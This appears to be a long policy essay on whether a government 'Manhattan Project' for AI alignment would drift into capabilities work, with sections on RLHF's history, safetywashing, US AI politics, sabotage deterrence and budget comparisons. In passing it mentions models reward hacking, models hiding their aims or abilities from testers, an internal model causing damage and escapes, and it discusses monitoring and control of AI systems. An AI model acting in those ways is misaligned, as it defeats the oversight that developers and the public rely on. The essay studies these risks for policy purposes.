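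Passing one test would not be enough, because companies might train their models until the tool no longer flagged problems, and new models might hide their flaws in new ways, much as the coronavirus mutated. The government could keep the test models secret and hold back part of the payment until the tool had worked on the next generation of models. It would also need to require AI companies to use the tools or let outsiders do so, because a company has little reason to buy something that might delay a release.

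Secure computing is probably the easiest part to specify. The government could pay for isolated data centres like those Hammond proposed, and hire people and AI systems to try to break in or out. Builders would receive full payment only if the centre withstood these attacks, and would earn more for each period without a breach. The government could order the first centres before researchers had settled what to study in them, as Warp Speed paid for doses before the trial results. Researchers with different ideas about alignment could use the same centre, so the money would be less likely to be wasted if one idea failed.

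Paying in advance for a solution to alignment, as with the billion-dollar prize suggested in Salon, would be a mistake for now. Vaccine makers knew that their product had to prevent illness, but nobody can yet write an equivalent requirement into an alignment contract. Writing one will take the kind of slow research that preceded the Covid vaccines, and an emergency programme is poorly suited to that. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticises the operation as temporary, reactive and limited to one disease, and *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* (Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues, 2026) reports that even research on RNA vaccines now faces more scrutiny over its funding. A government that wanted both an emergency programme and basic research would do better to pay for the research from a separate budget that does not end with the emergency.

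## Whether an alignment programme would turn into a capabilities programme

A government with secure data centres, capable models and skilled researchers would have most of what it needs to build more powerful AI, and it might do that instead of making AI safe. The programme's founders could plan for stronger models from the start, its research could improve products along with safety, or the politicians funding it could decide they wanted an advantage over rival countries.

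### Plans that include stronger models

Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond proposed that the state deliberately train stronger models. His plan was to spend several billion dollars on them, at a time when the highest estimate of GPT-4's training cost was $200 million. Under the plan, companies doing red-tier research would also follow a shared roadmap for creating and testing the most powerful models yet.

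Hammond wanted these models for research. But a model built to see whether it would deceive people would probably also be among the world's best at writing code and finding security flaws. Other government departments would want to use it, and Hammond did not say who could refuse them.

Judd Rosenblatt wrote in the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the project must prioritise both capabilities and alignment, and that solving alignment first would bring the country lasting technological dominance. Such a programme would do capabilities work from the start rather than drift into it. Rosenblatt did not say how to choose between the two aims if both needed the same computers.

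A government can avoid this risk by leaving the training of stronger models out of the programme, as the Salon writer wanted. The researchers would then depend on companies for the models they studied.

### Methods that make models more useful

Research can also raise capabilities unintentionally. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began partly as safety work. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which one looked better. They trained a system to predict the answers and used its predictions as the reward for training the robot. After about 900 comparisons, the robot had learned to do a backflip without anyone writing a formula for one. This offered a way to avoid what went wrong with the boat-racing program, whose designers had written down the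 wrong reward.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (learned numbers), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same kind of training and became a commercial success almost at once.

Some people in the safety field then argued that the method had done harm by turning a hard-to-control text predictor into a product, which drew investment and left less time to prepare for more dangerous systems. Christiano replied in early 2023 that the speed-up had been modest, because companies would soon have found another way to make their models usable. He also thought researchers had to get simple methods working before they could study harder failures. Neither side could show what would have happened without the method, so nobody knows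 how much it shortened the time to prepare.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models and found that, on many common safety tests, the models that did well were simply the ones with the most general ability and the most computing power used to train them. A developer could raise its score on such a test by training a bigger model, then present the result as progress on safety. The researchers recommended looking instead for "differential" progress, meaning improvements in safety that are out of proportion to improvements in everything else.

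A test that does not track general ability is not necessarily a good one, as the researchers pointed out, since a test that gave random scores would not track it either. Their data are from 2024, and newer tests may behave differently. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, so newer models do not always score better. In the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, general ability made overseers better, but in one game it helped the systems they oversaw even more.

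Managers of a crash programme may reward whatever raises scores on alignment tests. If those scores rise with general ability, a director under pressure can meet every target by training more capable models, without changing the programme's official aim.

Some alignment work improves products much more than other work does. A model that copies a software package instead of writing one has failed at its task, so companies have a strong reason to stop that kind of reward hacking themselves. Methods for finding a model's hidden aims do not make it better at writing code, and LawZero's Scientist AI will probably be less capable than ordinary models. A programme could favour this kind of work, where public money is also least likely to replace private money. But companies would adopt little of it unless required to, so the programme would look less successful than one that improved their products.

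### What the United States has paid for

Most of the evidence that politics would change the programme comes from the United States. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's first recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the top defence priority for AI supplies, much like the priority for scarce materials that Groves won in his first days. The recommendation did not mention alignment. Rosenblatt was trying to add alignment to a programme that others had designed as a race.

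Congress has not created that programme, but the Genesis Mission used the same comparison to the Manhattan Project. Trump described "a race for global technology dominance" in AI in the order that set up the mission, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The mission will train scientific AI models and create agents that test hypotheses and automate research, according to the text in the Federal Register (2025). Officials want to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years, according to Huxiu. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, in fields such as nuclear energy, fusion and quantum computing.

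The Genesis Mission was never set up to work on alignment, so it is not an example of an alignment programme turning into a capabilities programme. It does show what the US government chose to fund when it invoked the Manhattan Project and had more than $5 billion to spend. An alignment programme in the Energy Department would have to compete with it for laboratories and computers.

The Hugging Face incident made officials pay more attention to safety, but they did not respond by funding research on it. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to keep the models from hacking into outside systems. An internal team would check these controls, an outside auditor would check them again,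 and a committee of independent board members would make sure the company fixed any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law, and that the government neither appoints the auditors nor sets a common method of testing.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who would coordinate federal policy on AI, which he now calls "super intelligence". He wrote that its purpose was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World" and to protect Americans' interests (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton, who chairs it, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would leave the country more exposed to its adversaries. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* presents this as an argument that speed is a safeguard.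 An official who believes this could justify spending alignment money on capabilities as a safety measure.

The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, and asked the President's science advisers for a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The charter raises the possibility of requiring companies to report security breaches, but the Force must also report on the consequences of excessive regulation, according to *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times).

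In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. A memorandum directed it to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, and to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. By early December the companies had promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors before the end of the year. They want the independent committee that will judge their compliance with the accord to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

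These officials take some risks seriously, and a company that had to report every escape would be easier to hold to account. But they have offered no money for alignment research, and they usually justify their work by the need to stay ahead. If they led an alignment programme, they would probably have to justify it in the same way.

A new Congress could protect an alignment programme, but a later one could remove that protection. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

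Governments have already changed the purpose of safety bodies. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology as well. Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few months earlier, but that institute still launched the Alignment Project in July, so a new name or a new government does not always end the work. Britain also has less reason than the United States to turn such a programme into a race, because a race would depend on the leading AI companies and none of them is British.

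### Joseph Rotblat and the end of the German threat

The Manhattan Project shows that a programme can continue after people's reason for joining it has gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In an essay published in 1985, he recalled hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late in 1944, Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its effort to build a bomb. He asked to leave, and left on Christmas Eve. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. They heard instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

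Rotblat wrote this account four decades later, and nobody else recorded the dinner. But Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he regarded Russia as the enemy and ran the project on that basis. In May 1943 the committee overseeing him discussed using the first bomb against a Japanese fleet. The government had always wanted a bomb in time to use in the war, so the project stayed true to the government's goal and drifted only from the purpose that Rotblat and many of the refugee scientists had in mind.

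Researchers who joined a government programme to make AI safe could find themselves in the same position. Officials might have wanted an advantage over rivals from the start, so the government would have no change of aim to announce.

Rotblat also described why others stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. None of these reasons depended on Germany, so the work went on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. It also went on after the war. DuPont kept its promise to leave the bomb business and gave up Hanford in 1946, but General Electric took over the reactors.

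Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and a moral responsibility to use it. Rotblat's case is poor evidence of influence, because he left quietly and the project did not slow down. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had far more effect, probably because he was free to publish his reasons. Scientists in a secret programme would not have that freedom.

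### One project in place of a race between companies

Supporters of a state project can argue that companies are already racing, and that a government would find it easier to stop. A company that found strong evidence of danger could pause its own work, but its competitors would carry on. If the government ran the only large programme, it could act on the same evidence for the whole country. The programme's director could go to the President, who could seek an agreement with China. Hammond wanted his joint venture partly to prevent an arms race between the companies.

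Government control would probably also improve security. If a rival cannot steal the newest model, officials have less reason to fear that a pause would let that rival take the lead.

Nobody can study the strongest models without access to them. An internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and outside researchers could not have examined it beforehand. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. A programme that stayed away from powerful models would avoid one route to becoming a capabilities programme, but it might learn about each new danger only after a company's customers or victims did.

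These arguments depend on who would be in charge. Some national security officials have spent their careers managing nuclear weapons cautiously, while others have run reckless secret operations, and nobody can tell in advance which kind would run the programme. Even a cautious director would face pressure to keep going if a rival country seemed close behind, and a race between countries would then have replaced the race between companies.

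### Sabotage by rivals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, object that a state trying to build superintelligence first should expect a rival to threaten the project with cyberattacks or other sabotage before it could finish, because losing the race might mean permanent subjection. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Each side would know that the other could wreck its work, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks. They think that, with care, the threat could discourage destabilising projects and prevent a war.

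Hendrycks made the case again in The Economist later that month, in an article the Center for AI Safety lists as *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI* (2025).

Their objection is to a race for superintelligence, but an alignment programme could look a lot like one from the outside. If Hammond's plan were carried out, Chinese intelligence officers would see guarded data centres with no outside connections, the best American researchers under government direction, and training runs larger than any company's. They would have little reason to believe the purpose was safety. A programme that only studied existing models, or that let foreign scientists see its work, would be much less alarming.

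With this kind of deterrence, a government might misjudge how close its rival was and attack too early or too late, because a better training method is easier to hide than a chip factory or data centre. Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and that avoiding this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

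### Keeping the money on alignment

A government could give the programme its own budget of computing time as well as money. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a share of computing power over four years without saying how much would come each year, and the team reportedly never got close to that share. A law could set the programme's computing time in chip-hours per quarter and forbid the department from moving those hours elsewhere.

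In Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute suggested a similar rule for companies. Each would use at least 75% of its computing power to serve businesses, researchers and the public instead of improving its own systems, and the outside evaluators from the accord would check. By one estimate he cites, developers now use less than 40% to run their models. Thayer wants to keep pace with China and was not writing about an alignment programme, but such a programme could adapt his rule to limit training directly. The government could allow, say, 10% of the programme's chip-hours for training new models and reserve the rest for studying them. The limit would have to fall over time as training methods become more efficient.

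Publication would let outsiders see what the programme was doing. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes this furthest, describing a scenario in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The delay makes that openness safer. Without a delay, publishing a method as useful as learning from human feedback would speed up every developer. A programme could instead promptly publish its spending, tests and failures, and let a panel outside the department decide whether to hold back a method that raises capabilities. The panel would need access to everything, or officials could hide a change of direction by calling it sensitive.

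The programme would also need stopping conditions. Hammond hoped his project might produce evidence for shutting AI development down, but he did not say what evidence would be enough. Nobody had agreed that the Manhattan Project should stop if Germany had no bomb, so Rotblat could only leave it himself. A useful condition would specify the finding that triggers it, such as a model hiding its abilities from testers in several independent trials. It would also specify who decides, preferably someone other than the director, and what happens to the models and data centres afterwards.

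A future government could repeal any of these rules, so outsiders would need ways to notice a change early:

| What to watch | What would suggest a change of purpose |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours | The share that goes to training new models rises year after year |
| Test scores | The gains disappear after allowing for the models' general ability |
| Publications | Reports of failed experiments become rare |
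| Users | Other departments start using the programme's models for their own work |
| Budget requests | Officials defend the spending by pointing to a rival's progress |
| Stopping conditions | Officials loosen a condition as the programme gets close to it |

Any one of these signs alone could have an innocent explanation, such as researchers needing a new training run to check a theory. Several at once would be hard to explain away, particularly if officials also stopped publishing the figures.

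A small pilot would give better evidence than the present arguments. A government could run one for two years under these rules, then have auditors ask companies which of the pilot's results they had used and why. If companies had mostly used the results that improved their products and ignored the rest, the critics would be right about the research, even if officials had kept every promise.

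## How alignment funding compares with the Manhattan Project's budget

Proposals for an alignment Manhattan Project rarely include a worked-out budget. Samuel Hammond wanted several billion dollars for training models, while van Merwijk imagined a project costing tens or hundreds of billions. Either sum can look like "Manhattan Project scale", depending on how one converts 1940s dollars.

### What the bomb cost

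The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, roughly fifteen times the original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009).

The National Park Service puts Manhattan Project spending up to 1945 at about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in 2023 dollars. Other conversions differ because they use different price or wage measures. The Congressional Research Service used a general price index and got $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The historian Alex Wellerstein got $30 billion in 2012 dollars by adjusting for the pay of production workers, since most of the work was construction.

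The Congressional Research Service also compared the Manhattan Project with Apollo. Apollo cost far more, about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, but it took 14 years. At their peaks, both programmes used about 0.4% of the country's output. The Manhattan Project accounted for only 1% of federal spending in its peak year, against 2.2% for Apollo, because the wartime budget was so large.

Wellerstein (2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*) found that the contractors had 125,310 people at work in June 1944, 22 months after the Army set up its district. Gosling puts the number at about 130,000 and compares the project in size to the American car industry. Because workers kept leaving, contractors hired about 610,000 people in all by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people, or one American in 250, helped to make the wartime bombs.

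### Factories and laboratories

Most of that money and labour went into producing uranium and plutonium. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945:

| Site or purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
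| Research and development elsewhere | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% |

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) notes that popular accounts dwell on Los Alamos, which received 4% of the money. He reports that 73% of the total went on "plant", which he takes to mean construction and other one-off costs. Even at Los Alamos, about half the money was for plant. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

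### Two conversions

The project's share of national output is a fairer measure of the effort than its cost in today's prices, because the American economy has grown much faster than prices have. The yearly spending figures come from the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, which a reader copied out under Wellerstein's post on the workforce. Output was $224.4 billion in 1944, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Gross Domestic Product*. The four quarters of 2025 in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* add up to $30.77 trillion.

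| Year | Project spending | Share of US output | Same share of 2025 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | $16 million | 0.01% | $3 billion |
| 1943 | $345 million | 0.17% | $52 billion |
| 1944 | $939 million | 0.42% | $129 billion |
| 1945 | $610 million | 0.27% | $82 billion |
| 1946 | $281 million | 0.12% | $38 billion |

The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project's peak funding in 1946, at 0.4% of GDP, but that percentage fits only 1944. At the 1944 share, the US government would spend $129 billion in a year today. Matching the project's share of GDP in every year would cost about $304 billion, roughly ten times the project's inflation-adjusted cost.

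The second conversion keeps only the research. Los Alamos and the separate research budget together cost $144 million, or 7.6% of the total, so:

$129 billion × 7.6% = about $9.8 billion a year

This estimate assumes that research took the same share of spending in 1944 as over the whole period, and Brookings notes that nobody seems to know what each site cost in each year. What counts as research is also debatable. Adding the experimental reactor and laboratories at Oak Ridge, which cost $27 million, would raise the figure to about $11.6 billion, while counting only Los Alamos would lower it to about $5 billion.

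The two conversions differ by a factor of 13 because a bomb needs material that only enormous plants could make. Alignment has no known need for anything on that scale, except perhaps computing power. An advocate who asks for $129 billion a year is therefore also asking for the equivalent of those plants, and should say what they would produce.

### Counting alignment money and people

Nobody publishes complete accounts of alignment funding. The larger grants already described are Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution, C$300 million for LawZero from Canada and Germany, and £27 million from Britain's Alignment Project. Sampura Research, a new non-profit, has raised $6.5 million and has pledges of another $4.2 million, according to NDTV Profit. These total roughly $420 million, but most of the recipients will spend the money over several years.

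This sum leaves out smaller grants, ordinary university research and, above all, the AI companies' own teams. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimated that more than 500 people, mostly in companies, worked full-time on the largest research agenda alone. Don Byrd estimated that the whole safety field had about 500 people in 2022. The total depends on whether one counts only people whose main job is safety, or also professors who spend a day or two a week on it and engineers who make products more reliable. If 1,000 to 2,000 people now work full-time on alignment, and each costs $500,000 to $1 million a year including computing, the field spends between $500 million and $2 billion a year.

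Any figure for current alignment spending is a guess, since companies do not disclose what their teams cost, but it is good enough for a rough comparison. The Manhattan Project's research share, at $9.8 billion, would be about five to twenty times present spending on alignment, and its full peak share would be 65 to 260 times. The gap in staff is smaller. Wellerstein thinks Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand staff at most, so alignment may already employ about as many people as the laboratory that designed the bomb, although they work for dozens of employers on different problems.

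The total for alignment funding depends heavily on whether it includes Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It has raised a reported $8 billion, according to Singh, which is 50 times Resolution's grant. But it also intends to advance capabilities, while keeping safety ahead of them, and outsiders cannot tell how it divides the money. Counting all of it as alignment funding could therefore make the field look richer than it is.

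Safe Superintelligence is one of 29 new AI laboratories that raised a combined $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35% have released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half have published code. Investors will evidently fund research before there is a product to sell, which weakens Hammond's argument that only a government would. But investors still expect an eventual return, and the laboratories' aims vary widely. Thinking Machines Lab, for instance, raised $2 billion to build AI that extends human will and judgement, and sells researchers a tool for customising models.

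Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That equals about 2.4% of American output in 2025, nearly six times the share of output spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Some of the money will go on data centres abroad and on computing unrelated to AI. If the estimate for alignment funding is roughly right, the field receives between 70 cents and $2.80 for every $1,000 these four companies invest.

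### How much more the field could use

That ratio alone does not show that alignment is underfunded, though advocates see it as proof of neglect. A city spends far more on buildings than on its fire brigade even when the brigade is large enough. A better question is how much useful work another billion dollars would buy. This depends on the field's absorptive capacity, meaning how much money it can turn into useful work in a given time.

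The Manhattan Project could absorb money quickly because it mostly needed skills that many people already had. In an average month, construction lost about 20% of its workers at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge, but the plants were still built because contractors could replace carpenters and pipefitters. An alignment laboratory that lost a fifth of its researchers every month would soon have few people who understood its experiments.

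Experienced researchers must give up some of their own research to train new ones. Suppose the field has 1,500 researchers, doubles every two years, and costs $1 million a year per researcher. It would take between five and six years to have enough people to spend $9.8 billion a year, and about thirteen years to spend $129 billion a year. A larger budget could shorten this by drawing in scientists from other fields, as Colbourn hoped to do with very high pay, but they would still need someone to show them which questions matter.

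Sampura's short history suggests that alignment research is limited by both money and people. Rishub Jain, a co-founder, worked on safety at Google DeepMind, where he helped show in 2024 that people and AI systems together spotted problems better than AI systems alone. The advantage was modest, and his colleagues did not think it worth pursuing. Jain continued in his spare time and paid for some of the computing himself. When he asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover expenses, the funder encouraged him to come back with a more ambitious proposal.

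The grant let an experienced researcher continue work that a company had set aside. The funder was looking for larger projects than the researcher had planned, and Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving noted how few people work on such problems. Jain's idea may not succeed, but testing it is cheap, at about $10.7 million. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts that a general-purpose judge of AI behaviour can replace tests designed for particular uses.

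Britain's Alignment Project could have funded every proposal on its shortlist, at the average award, for less than £20 million more. That it turned down most of its applicants therefore doesn't necessarily mean it was severely short of money.

Computing power is easier to buy than experience. A government with several billion dollars could rent or build data centres, though it would compete for chips with companies planning to spend hundreds of billions. It would still need the companies' agreement or a legal requirement to get access to the strongest unreleased models.

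AI agents could ease the shortage of researchers, because a programme can run more agents as soon as it has the computers. Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers used about 1,600 short training runs, which took about 800 hours of processing in total. That would cost a few thousand dollars at normal rental prices, not counting the cost of running the agents. Repeating the work on the largest models would cost far more, and a crash programme could spend a great deal that way.

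Where no score separates good results from bad, though, money spent on agents would mostly give the scarce experts more work to check. If researchers found reliable ways to judge such work, computing power would become more like the Manhattan Project's uranium, something a government could buy in bulk, and the larger of the two conversions would become more relevant.

### Finding out whether money is the limit

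Better reporting would remove some of the guesswork. Companies could report each year how many people and how much computing they devote to alignment, using a shared definition and listing separately the work that also improves products. Governments and philanthropic funders could do the same, and also report how many of the positions they funded went unfilled.

A funder could test directly how much more money alignment research can use well. It would hold a lottery to fund half of the proposals that fell just below its usual cut-off. Two years later, reviewers who did not know which projects were which would compare the results with those of the proposals just above the cut-off. If the two groups did about equally well, the funder should raise its budget and repeat the test with the next group down. If the lottery-funded projects produced little or could not find staff, the next grant should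 go to training researchers instead. The test would be most reliable for work with measurable results.
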